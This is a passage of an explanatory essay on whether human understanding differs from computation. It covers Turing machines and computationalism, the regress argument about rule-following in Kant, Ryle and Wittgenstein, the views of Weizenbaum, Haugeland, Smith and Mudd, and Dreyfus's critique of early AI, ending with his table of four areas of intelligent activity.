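# Human understanding and computer calculation: the arguments for a difference, and the record of predictions of general AI

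## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Philosophers of mind ask whether human understanding is a kind of calculation. People have raised this question about artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that do what people do by thinking, since the field began. A pocket calculator multiplies three by four and shows 12 every time. A child who lays out three rows of four buttons is slower and may miscount, but can come to see why the answer has to be twelve, why four rows of three must give the same number, and what happens if somebody takes a row away. Some philosophers and scientists hold that the child has something no calculator has, that faster calculation will never supply it, and that people who say general AI is imminent are repeating a mistake of the 1950s and 1960s. Others hold that the child's brain is also computing, with a far better program.

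In this debate, understanding is grasping what something means or why it matters, well enough to act suitably in cases nobody foresaw. This definition leaves open the disputed question of whether a machine could understand. Calculation is much easier to define, because mathematicians already did so in the 1930s.

### A calculation done by hand

To calculate is to produce outputs by following an algorithm, a definite procedure that fixes every step and can be followed without understanding what the steps are about. Logicians call such a method "mechanical", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for it. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error; a person could carry it out with paper and pencil; and it requires no insight or ingenuity.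 Most of the dispute about minds is about the last condition.

Here is a complete example. The only symbols are 0, 1 and x, and there are three rules:

1. Replace x0 with 0xx.
2. Replace 1 with 0x.
3. Delete 0.

At each step, take the first rule on the list that fits anywhere in the string, apply it at the leftmost place where it fits, and go back to the top of the list. Stop when no rule fits. Starting from 101, the work goes like this:

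| Rule applied | Resulting string |
|---|---|
| (start) | 101 |
| 2 | 0x01 |
| 1 | 00xx1 |
| 2 | 00xx0x |
| 1 | 00x0xxx |
| 1 | 000xxxxx |
| 3 | 00xxxxx |
| 3 | 0xxxxx |
| 3 | xxxxx |

In binary notation, 101 means five, and the procedure has turned it into five marks. The procedure works for any binary number, and a clerk who has never heard of binary can carry it out correctly by matching shapes.

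Somebody who knows binary can see why the rules work. Each place in a binary number counts for twice the place to its right, so a mark that moves right past a 0 has to become two marks, which is all rule 1 does. That person can also see why the order of the rules matters. If the clerk deletes the middle 0 first, 101 becomes 11, and the rules then produce three marks instead of the correct five. A 0 can be deleted safely only from the front of a number. The clerk can follow the three rules without knowing any of this, because none of it is in them.

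A formal system is a set of symbols, some starting formulas, and mechanical rules for deriving further formulas. If we take 101 as the starting formula and drop the instruction about order, the example becomes a small formal system. The rules now allow various moves but require none, and we can derive both xxxxx and xxx. Modern logic has the same structure on a larger scale, with axioms as the starting formulas and rules of inference for the moves.

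### Why all digital computers are equivalent

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing reduced the clerk's work to a few simple operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines a Turing machine as having a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the symbol on that square determine what it writes there, which way it moves and what state it enters next. A finite table of these rules is the whole program. To add 3 and 4, we write 3 as four 1s and 4 as five 1s (a number n takes n + 1 marks, so that zero has a mark too), with a 0 between the two blocks. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right until it meets the 0, and changes that to a 1, which makes nine 1s in a row. It then goes back, erases one more, and halts, leaving eight 1s, which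 stand for 7. The machine needs four states and a halt to do this.

Turing argued that for any mechanical method a person could follow, there is a machine of this type that could follow it too. Nobody can prove this, because "mechanical method" is an informal notion, but almost all computer scientists accept it. He also proved that a single universal machine can reproduce the behaviour of any machine of this type by reading that machine's table from its own tape. This is possible because the table is itself a string of symbols. An ordinary personal computer is universal in this sense until it runs out of memory.

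Turing (1950) concluded in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that "all digital computers are in a sense equivalent". The Manchester computer he was using could store about 165,000 binary digits. With enough extra storage and time, it could compute any function a modern data centre can.

This result ignores the resources a computation needs, and some functions that are computable in theory would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. It also covers only which outputs go with which inputs, not how a machine gets from one to the other.

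If a critic could show that understanding is not the running of any program, this equivalence means the conclusion would also hold for next year's chips, which add speed and memory but no new kind of operation. But the complaint that existing programs do badly could stop being true if somebody found a better program for the same hardware.

### The view that thinking is computing

Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, which a suitable machine could also carry out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, its supporters hold that the mind is literally a computing system, not just similar to one, and that neurons, silicon chips or even pulleys and levers could run the same computation. They need not hold that anyone can program a mind the way they program a laptop, that it has an endless tape like a Turing machine's,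 or that it does one thing at a time. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, counts the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and language tasks as one source of support for the view.

How much the view claims depends on what "computation" means. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the weakest reading covers any processing of information, while the classical reading requires digital steps of the kind a Turing machine takes. Almost nobody denies that brains process information. An argument against the classical reading may therefore not refute the weak one, so it helps to ask which reading each argument is against.

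The boldest version came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they hypothesized that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined such a system as a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, joins them into expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. For example, a file name designates a file because a machine given the name can open or erase the file.

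By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence, people included, would turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any such system, if large enough, could be organised to show general intelligence. By "general intelligent action" they meant behaviour with the scope of human action, which suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented this as an empirical claim, like the claim that living things consist of cells, and wrote that it could be false.

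Newell and Simon agreed that formal logic had made progress by treating symbols as meaningless tokens in a game. But they thought computer science had since restored designation, which programs acquired in the mid-1950s when programmers began to build data out of symbols that gave access to other symbols. Their critics doubt that this kind of access amounts to meaning.

### Following a rule and fitting one

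Fitting a rule is different from following one. A planet's elliptical orbit fits an equation, but the planet would move the same way if nobody had ever written the equation down. A learner driver who stops at a red light because of a rule in the driving handbook is following that rule, since it guides the driver, who could have misread or ignored it. Fluent speakers often fit rules without following them. English speakers put "big" before "red" in "a big red bus", but few of them could state the rule that their speech fits. Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully state.

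Turing relied on the same distinction in 1950, when he answered the objection that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He granted that nobody could write down what a person should do in every circumstance. Rules for stopping at red lights and going at green ones, for example, don't cover a faulty light that shows both. But he argued that the lack of complete "rules of conduct", which people can be conscious of and act on, does not show a lack of "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature as they apply to the human body. His example of such a law was that a man will squeak if you pinch him.

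It is also hard to show that such laws are absent. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester machine that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for an untried number. The example shows that behaviour can look lawless from outside even when a short program determines all of it. It does not show that human behaviour is like that, and Turing did not claim to have a convincing positive argument.

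A digital computer is hard to group with either the planet or the driver. Unlike the planet, it physically stores its instructions, and its circuits respond to them. But philosophers still argue about whether a circuit that cannot do otherwise is following an instruction in the sense that the driver follows the handbook.

### Written rules and trained weights

Symbolic AI, the dominant kind until the 1980s, works from rules and facts that programmers write down. The classic example is Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist of 1956. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and found a simpler proof for one of them. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who became the best-known critic of AI, had symbolic AI in mind when he began arguing in the 1960s that human skill does not consist of rules.

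A neural network's behaviour depends instead on numbers called weights. The network consists of many simple units, and each connection between units has a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. In training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the output its designers wanted, changes all the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, and usually trained further to answer, reason and use tools.

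These networks still calculate in the strict sense, because they run on digital computers and every multiplication follows an instruction. But the instructions cover only the arithmetic. No programmer wrote the rules of English into a language model, so its grammatical sentences fit rules that nobody gave it. Something in the weights may work like such rules, which experiments can test. The argument that nobody could ever write down all the rules of common sense is therefore a serious objection to symbolic AI, but it needs much more support before it applies to a trained network. The argument that no calculation amounts to understanding applies equally to both.

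### Four claims, and how far they are independent

General AI, often AGI for "artificial general intelligence", means AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions differ over how much work and how well, so each forecast has to be read with its own. Sceptics about general AI commonly assert four things together:

1. The claim about minds is that human understanding is not computation.
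2. The claim about performance is that no digital computer will match what people can do by understanding.
3. The claim about direction is that present progress in computing is not bringing machines closer to human intelligence.
4. The claim about forecasts is that predictions of imminent general AI have been, and still are, overconfident.

A computer could perform as well as a person without understanding anything. A simulated storm gets nothing wet, and perhaps a simulated thinker would understand nothing, however good its answers. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that certain possible machines could pass Turing's test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, without anything close to real thought. Turing himself treated performance and thinking as separate questions. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than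 a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, and he called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Someone who believed that no machine understands anything could still have accepted his forecast.

Conversely, understanding might be entirely computation but need more memory or time than any digital computer will ever have.

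The claim about direction concerns whether research is getting closer to its goal, which is a separate question from whether the goal is possible. A computationalist can think that the AI research of a given decade brought nobody closer, just as breeding faster horses brought nobody closer to the telegraph, even though the telegraph was possible. People also mean different things by "closer". If a program comes to do more of what people do while working less like a brain, two observers can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is getting closer.

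Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. The goal had always been achievable, although Simon was wrong about how long it would take.

The independence is not complete. If no digital computer will ever match human performance, then every forecast that one will do so by a given date is false. The converse does not hold. A long string of missed dates is good evidence that the forecasters were bad at predicting dates, but much weaker evidence that what they forecast cannot happen.

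## The argument that applying rules takes judgement, which is not itself a rule

One argument for the claim about minds is that a rule is useless until someone notices that it applies. Suppose a guest who finds parties hard asks a friend how close to stand when talking to people, and the friend answers, "About an arm's length." That is a decent rule, but the room is too loud to hear anyone at that distance, so the friend adds that you stand closer when it is noisy. Now the guest needs to know how loud counts as noisy, and whether to step forward when a tray of glasses crashes to the floor. The friend could give a figure, such as halving the distance above 70 decibels. But the other person may be lip-reading and need some room, or may have a streaming cold, or may have just begun to cry. Even with a rule about colds or tears, the guest would still have to notice that this is a case for it.

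Most people stand in about the right place and could not say how they do it. Philosophers have drawn a general argument from cases like this one:

1. To act on a rule, a person has to settle whether it applies to the case at hand, and how.
2. Suppose the person settles this by using a second rule.
3. The second rule is a rule too, so the person has to settle whether and how it applies.
4. If only a further rule can ever settle such things, the series never ends and the person never acts.
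5. People do act. So at some point they apply a rule without using another rule to do it.

Philosophers call an endless series of this kind a regress, and "judgement" is the traditional name for whatever people are doing at step 5. The conclusion is only that judgement is not looking up another rule, which leaves open what judgement is.

The regress is a different objection from the complaint that no list of rules could cover every situation. Turing accepted that complaint and illustrated it with a faulty traffic light. The regress would remain even if the list were complete. If a vast book gave the right distance for every possible conversation, its owner would still have to recognise which conversation they were in to find the right page.

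### What Kant, Ryle and Wittgenstein put at the end of the series

Immanuel Kant made this argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgement as "the capacity to subsume under rules" (as quoted in translation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*). To subsume something under a rule is to recognise it as a case of that rule. Kant argued that logic cannot give general instructions for doing this, because any instruction would be another rule, which would also take judgement to apply. He concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach, and added in a footnote that the lack of it is what we call stupidity and cannot be cured. A doctor may know every rule of medicine and still fail to see which one fits a particular patient, because he lacks either the talent or practice on real cases. Kant thought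 that worked examples were useful mainly because they sharpen judgement.

Kant used "understanding" for the capacity to form and hold rules, so what people in the debate about machines now call understanding is closer to his "judgement". In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he also widened judgement to cover cases where we have a particular thing but no rule for it yet. Someone who talks to a neighbour through a car window for the first time, and finds a comfortable way to do it, is exercising judgement in this wider sense.

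The English philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the regress against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that doing something intelligently means first considering some truths about how to do it and then acting on them. He argued, in a 1945 lecture called *Knowing How and Knowing That* and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), that considering truths is itself something people do well or badly. A person can dwell on irrelevant truths, or on the right ones at the wrong moment. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, nobody could ever begin. Ryle imagined a poor chess player who learns every maxim of good play from a strong one but keeps losing because he never sees when a maxim matters. He also noted that wits make good jokes but cannot cite the principles behind them. So knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain things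 are true, and Ryle thought the know-how usually came first.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed Ryle's regress argument in *Knowing How* (2001). They argued that Ryle wrongly assumed that people can use knowledge only by first considering it. Someone who knows that a door opens when you turn the knob and push will use that knowledge to leave a room without thinking about the door. If they are right, know-how may be a kind of knowledge of facts. But they stop the regress by accepting its conclusion, since a person who opens the door without thinking has applied knowledge without consulting anything further.

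Ludwig Wittgenstein made the strongest form of this argument by applying it to arithmetic, where rules seem to leave nothing to judgement. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher asks a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil is puzzled, having thought that this was how to go on. The pupil may have taken the order as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on", which fits all the earlier answers. The teacher could rule out that reading only with more words, which the pupil could also take in an odd way. Wittgenstein's general point was that any action can be made to agree with a given rule under some interpretation. Under one interpretation of the rule, even the newcomer at the party who stands an arm's length *behind* people is following it correctly.

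He took this to show that grasping a rule cannot always mean interpreting it. At some point people simply act as they were trained to, and others who share the practice accept or correct what they do. He wrote that when he has run out of reasons, he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

Kant, Ryle and Wittgenstein agree that something other than a rule ends the regress, but they disagree about what it is. For Kant it is an individual talent, for Ryle a skill, and for Wittgenstein a way of acting that people learn from one another. Hubert Dreyfus later used the regress as part of a longer case against artificial intelligence, which none of the three had been attacking.

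### Where the series ends in a computer

A computer does not get stuck in the regress. If a line in a program adds two numbers, another program translates that line into machine instructions, each of which is a pattern of high and low voltages. When the pattern for adding reaches the processor, some transistors switch on and others off, and current flows through the circuit that adds. No part of the processor has to interpret the pattern or judge whether to add. Each level of instructions depends on a simpler one, and the lowest level depends on the physical behaviour of the circuits.

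The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against Ryle in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). He described a little man who lives in the head and keeps a library. When you want to tie your shoes, the little man takes down the volume on shoe-tying, reads the first instruction and presses the matching button. This seems to leave unexplained how the little man reads. Fodor answered that complicated instructions break down into simpler ones, until they are so elementary that the nervous system carries them out directly. Instructions at that level don't have to be read, so the explanation no longer needs the little man.

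So a mechanism can be the thing "other than a rule" that step 5 requires. The regress does not rule this out, so it does not by itself show that people are not machines.

Followers of Wittgenstein answer that physics explains what a machine *will* do, whereas a rule fixes what it *ought* to do. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) illustrates this with an invented operation, "quus", which gives the same results as plus for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke asks what makes it true that someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 has meant plus all along, and not quus. An adding machine does not settle the question, because it has only so many parts, and some of them may melt or jam. If it prints 5 for 68 + 57, we call that a fault because we know what the designer wanted. Its physical parts alone do not determine whether it is a broken adding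 machine or a working quus machine.

Turing recognised much of this in 1950. He distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designer intended, from errors of conclusion, such as printing a false equation. He wrote that an error of conclusion can arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. He was answering people who said that machines cannot make mistakes, but his distinction also implies that the circuitry alone does not determine whether an output is correct.

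This supports a difference between people and machines less than it seems to. Neurons also misfire, brains are also finite, and nothing in a brain scan marks one firing pattern as the right one. Kripke's puzzle was originally about a person. If the solution is that a community of speakers corrects its members, we would still need a reason why no machine could be one of the members it trains and corrects. Wittgenstein's followers have offered such reasons, mostly to do with sharing a human form of life, but these are separate from the regress argument.

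The hardware reply shows that the regress stops, but not that it stops anywhere sensible. A robot with a distance sensor and a motor could stay exactly 70 centimetres from anybody who speaks to it. Its regress ends in the motor, without any interpretation, but it would stay 70 centimetres away even from a sobbing friend. Whether a mechanism could do as well as a tactful person is a question about what people can build.

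### Turing's answer, and what is left of the argument

Turing distinguished conscious rules of conduct from natural laws of behaviour in reply to an argument closely related to the regress. As he reconstructed it, the argument was that anyone who lived entirely by a fixed set of rules would be a mere machine, that nobody has such a set, and that people are therefore not machines. He doubted that anyone ever put it quite like this. The argument is invalid, because there may be machines that have no rules of conduct either. By the same reasoning, if Rex were a spaniel he would be a dog, but he is not a spaniel, so he cannot be a dog.

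Turing then repaired his opponents' argument by replacing "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". He thought this version was valid because anything regulated by such laws is some sort of machine, and any such machine is regulated by such laws. But the new version needs the premise that no laws of behaviour govern people, and Turing's unpredictable Manchester program had shown that failing to find such laws would prove little.

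Turing knew that "some sort of machine" was a loose phrase, which could cover anything that obeys laws of nature, even a thunderstorm. A digital computer is a discrete-state machine, meaning that it moves in jumps between definite states. Turing said that the nervous system is not one, because a small difference in the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell can make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. So even if human bodies obey laws, he needed another step to conclude that a digital computer could behave like a person.

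Turing argued for this with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities instead of digits. No digital computer could predict exactly what such a machine would answer. But if an interrogator asked for the value of π, a digital computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The computer only has to give the right sort of answer, which it can do without copying the other machine's inner workings. This is persuasive for π. But nobody in 1950 could say what the right distribution of answers was for a person deciding where to stand beside someone who is crying, or how to get a computer to produce it, and Turing offered no proof that it was possible.

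Turing did offer an image that suits the regress. When we study the mind, we find some operations that we can explain mechanically, and we set these aside as a skin that we must strip off to reach the real mind. Underneath we find another skin, and strip that off too. He asked whether we ever reach the real mind, or only a last skin with nothing inside it. People who argue from the regress tend to assume that there is a core and that it is judgement. Turing thought there might be nothing but skins, though he acknowledged that he was giving "recitations tending to produce belief" and not a proof.

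The argument still shows that explicit rules do not explain intelligent action, because using them well already takes intelligence. That holds for people, and it was a fair warning to programmers who hoped to capture common sense by writing enough of it down. But a mechanism could still explain intelligent action if it worked without consulting rules at the level where judgement happens. Neural networks are an obvious candidate, because their programmers write no rules for the task. Kant's remark that judgement comes from practice on examples could even serve as a rough description of how these networks get their weights. The regress therefore counts against one version of the view that thinking is computing, in which the mind consults statements of what to do, but it leaves the claim about performance open.

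### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Some writers have used "judgement" to make a different point, about which decisions people should hand over to computers. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to it through a program he had written.

Weizenbaum published ELIZA in 1966. It carried on typed conversations by searching each sentence for keywords. Each keyword had patterns for taking the sentence apart and templates for building a reply from the pieces. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", kept the word between them, and printed "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or went back to an earlier remark. The best-known set of patterns imitated the kind of psychotherapist who reflects the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this role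 because a therapist can know almost nothing about the world and still sound sensible.

People's reactions to ELIZA appalled Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him write the program for months, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists wrote that such programs could one day treat large numbers of patients. Others took ELIZA as a sign that computers would soon understand English in general, although he had tried to explain that it understood nothing. The people using it supplied the understanding themselves. ELIZA is still the clearest case of how little a fluent reply proves, because anyone can read its rules and see that the program did not understand what a mother was.

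In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. He used "deciding" to mean calculation. A program can find the best option if it is given the options and a way of scoring them. Choosing takes judgement, because the chooser has to settle what matters and may have to weigh things that share no common unit. For example, someone choosing between a promotion abroad and staying near an ill parent can give each option points, but has to judge how many points staying near the parent should get, and that judgement settles most of the choice.

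Weizenbaum mostly denied that this argument sets a limit on what machines can do, though readers often take it that way. He saw no bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle reach, but he thought that intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, because the computer would not have grown up as a human being among others. By his account, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions, and that some might even be correct, but objected that the decisions would rest on grounds no human being should accept. He concluded that people should not give computers tasks that call for wisdom, since nobody knew how to make computers wise.

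In his review, McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He had a point, since Weizenbaum never clearly explained why grounds that lead to good verdicts should be unacceptable because of where they came from. A defender can answer that a court owes the accused reasons from somebody who is answerable for them, even when the verdict is correct. That seems right, but it would apply equally to a machine that judged better than any human.

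### Haugeland and Smith on caring

John Haugeland, an American philosopher, wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". To follow even a simple story, a reader has to see why a character is ashamed or what someone stands to lose. Haugeland thought that only a being with a self, and with something at stake in its own life, could see these things.

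In 1979 this was partly a claim about performance, and that part now looks wrong. Current language models discuss shame and embarrassment in stories at length and mostly get them right. So either these systems care about something, which few people believe, or a system can give the answers without caring. A defender of Haugeland can still make the claim about minds, that the models produce what an understanding reader would say without having the understanding. That position is consistent, but it gives up the practical prediction that made the original remark so striking.

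Brian Cantwell Smith drew heavily on Haugeland's work to build a more careful account in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning" and agreed that they do it superbly. He reserved "judgement" for deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. Central to judgement, for Smith, is holding one's descriptions answerable to the world. Suppose that a program labels an X-ray "pneumonia" and a blood test suggests otherwise. A good doctor knows that the label and the test cannot both be right about the patient's lungs, and that the actual state of the lungs is what matters. Out of concern for the patient, the doctor will drop the label or distrust the test. Smith held that a reckoning system has labels and numbers but doesn't understand the difference between its labels and the thing they describe, and has no commitment to getting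 that thing right.

Smith argued that neither symbolic AI nor deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was heading towards judgement, but he did not claim that no artefact could ever have it. His book therefore belongs mainly with the claim about direction. His view is hard to test. We could check whether a program revises its label when the blood test comes in, and some now do. If Smith replies that the program must also care, then no test result would count against him, and the dispute moves to what caring is and how we recognise it in one another. His warnings about use are less affected by this difficulty. He feared that people would rely on reckoning where the situation needs judgement, and that they would become so impressed with reckoning that they expected nothing more from human beings.

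### Mudd: Hume's reason and Kant's

Sasha Mudd, a philosopher who works on Kant, made a version of the argument in her essay *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, published in *Aeon* on 1 October 2026. It opens with a computer scientist saying in a lecture hall that language models optimise and get better at it through experience, and that this is what intelligence is. Mudd traces this definition to an older dispute, in a passage quoted at length by Science and Culture Today, an outlet sympathetic to her conclusion. David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought that reason finds the means to what we want but has no authority over what we want. Kant thought that reason can also ask whether an end is worth having, and whether pursuing it treats other people as persons or as tools. In Mudd's account of Kant, a merely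 mechanical being is driven by its earlier states, whereas a rational being can imagine a friendship repaired or a law reformed and act to bring it about.

Picturing situations that do not yet exist is the weakest part of the contrast between humans and computers, because a chess program also represents positions that have never occurred and acts to reach one of them. But the program does not question whether winning at chess is worthwhile, so the argument has to rest on the human ability to question goals.

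Downes (2026), in a commentary on *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, admires its account of Hume and Kant but rejects its conclusion. He also points out that Mudd leaves out Hume's moral sense. Hume thought that people do care whether their ends are good, but judge this by feeling rather than reason. If he was right, people do have something that a bare optimiser lacks, but it is a set of sentiments, and we don't need Kant's free reason to explain it.

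Some of Kant's tests for ends also look rather like procedures. One is whether you could will, without contradiction, that everybody act on your principle, and computers are good at checking for contradictions. But the regress returns, because someone must first decide how to describe the action. Elizabeth Anscombe complained in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that Kant's test is useless until this is settled. "Telling a lie" fails, for example, while "telling a murderer a lie to save a life" may pass. Choosing between the descriptions takes judgement, by Kant's own account of it, and whether a machine could learn to choose well is as open here as it was in the party example.

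Mudd's argument is stronger when she writes about use. She argues that if people define intelligence as hitting a target, whoever controls the objective chooses the target. Neely (2026), in *Boards ask how a model performs*, quotes her warning that "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture". Neely, who advises companies on AI, gives the example of a team that picks cost per contact as its measure because it is easy to count. The pilot scheme does well by that measure, but a year and a half later no one in the firm can name the person who made it the system's goal, a problem that a better optimiser would make worse.

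Mudd's deeper worry is about people. Downes quotes her asking what happens if we get so used to being "predicted, nudged, ranked and served" that we lose confidence in asking which ends deserve our allegiance. In an earlier column for *Prospect*, she ranked the danger of a society that stops learning things the slow way above both rogue AI and job losses. Kant said that people can practise judgement but can't be taught it. On that view, people who hand their judgement to a machine lose practice even when the machine gets the answer right.

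## Dreyfus's argument from skill, relevance and the body

Hubert Dreyfus used the idea that judgement is not rule-following to predict what digital computers would fail to do. In the early 1960s he taught theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where students told him that the university's AI researchers were making those theories obsolete. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, describes how Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, and how that research organisation then hired Hubert to assess the work of Newell and Simon. They criticised his report fiercely, but RAND released it anyway.

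In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus argued that programs for games, logic puzzles and translation had done well at first and then stalled. He compared the programmers to alchemists, who had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and so spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He later called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy. He thought the programs had all stalled because they lacked the human ways of handling information that keep people from ever meeting the difficulties programmers were struggling to overcome.

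### What people do and programs leave out

Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and compared what they said with the steps of a program. One chess player began by saying he noticed an undefended rook. He then worked out that if he pushed a pawn and the bishop retreated, he could give check with his queen and capture the rook. Dreyfus called this calculation "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it, but he wanted to know how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, which is too few to find the rook by checking every possibility.

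Dreyfus's explanation was "fringe consciousness", an idea he took from the psychologist William James. The player is dimly aware of the whole board, and cues outside his attention make one part of it look promising or dangerous. Similarly, the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a mere façade because you are marginally aware of the rooms behind it.

Simon would have answered that the player had searched unconsciously until he hit on the rook. Dreyfus asked why the player then changed to slow conscious counting if this hidden search was fast and accurate, and, if it was not, what he gained by the change. But a quick, rough process could pick a few moves and a slow, exact one could check them. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, worked roughly this way. A neural network proposed likely moves, and a search then counted out what would follow.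 So a digital computer can do something like noticing the rook, though not by the hand-written rules of thumb that programmers were looking for in 1965.

The ability to tell the essential from the accidental came up in Newell and Simon's work on the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve logic problems the way people do. One rule of the logic lets you go from "A and B" to A, and also to B. The program handled these as two separate moves. A student working on the same problem made both at once, and Newell and Simon suggested that he had perhaps taken two steps and reported them together. Dreyfus thought it more likely that the student simply saw that the two halves of the expression played the same part at that stage.

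Dreyfus had better evidence in the way the researchers taught their program to plan. They sorted its twelve operations into eight that changed an expression in an important way, such as cutting "P or P" down to "P", and four that made only a small difference, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program could then solve a simplified problem, ignoring the small differences, and use the answer as a guide to the full one. The method was good, but people had decided which operations mattered before the program started, and he thought the insight lay in that decision.

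Dreyfus illustrated tolerance for ambiguity with the phrase "stand near me". Said to a child in a crowd, it may mean "press up against me", and said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed, it may mean "stand one mile away". Neither hearer gets or needs an exact distance, because the speaker's purpose narrows the meaning enough. Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not leave the meaning partly vague in this way, because it has to work on data that are already definite.

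He also thought that recognising complicated patterns takes all of these abilities together. Someone who has seen a few typical Cézannes can recognise an unfamiliar one without being able to list what the paintings have in common. Some patients with brain injuries have lost this kind of recognition and have to count a figure's sides, remember that a triangle has three, and conclude that the figure is a triangle. Dreyfus thought that computers recognised everything this way.

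### How a program might get stuck

Dreyfus conceded that none of this set a limit on what machines could do, since clever programming might achieve the same results in another way. To show that there was a limit, he turned from how people process information to the information itself. He argued that trying to put everyday information into exact form creates one of three kinds of problem for a program.

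One of Dreyfus's arguments is that countless facts might matter to a decision. Somebody betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, and if it ignored them it would sometimes lose to a person who happened to know. Dreyfus supported this with an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, the "pen" in "The box was in the pen" has to mean a playpen, because a toy box would not fit into a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could work this out, because people know too many facts for anyone to list. Current language models translate the sentence correctly.

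A program may also face a regress when it has to decide which facts and operations are essential to a problem. It needs a planning program to pick them out, and the planning program needs its own way of telling what is essential. This resembles the regress of rules, but Dreyfus added a reason why people escape it. What is essential depends on our goals, which depend on our needs, and we often don't know what we need until we have found it. A person may start with only a vague sense that something is wrong and learn what it was only when something fixes it, so a programmer cannot enter that need as data at the start.

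The remaining problem is that the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend partly on that word. If a program needs the definite meaning of every other word before it can determine the meaning of any one, it can't begin. Dreyfus found the same circular dependence in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is possible, but working those out requires knowing which pieces are in danger. A human player judges danger just precisely enough to choose a move.

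### Four areas, and where he put the boundary

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers could go in each.

| Area | Examples | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context do not matter | memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation, finding a way through a maze by trial and error | programmable |
| Non-formal: meaning and context matter, and nobody can spell them out | guessing riddles, translating ordinary language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | not programmable |
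| Simple formal: exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | noughts and crosses, checkers (draughts), reading a typed page | programmable |
| Complex formal: exact rules, but too many possibilities to go through | chess, Go, proofs in harder mathematics | programmable only to a small extent |

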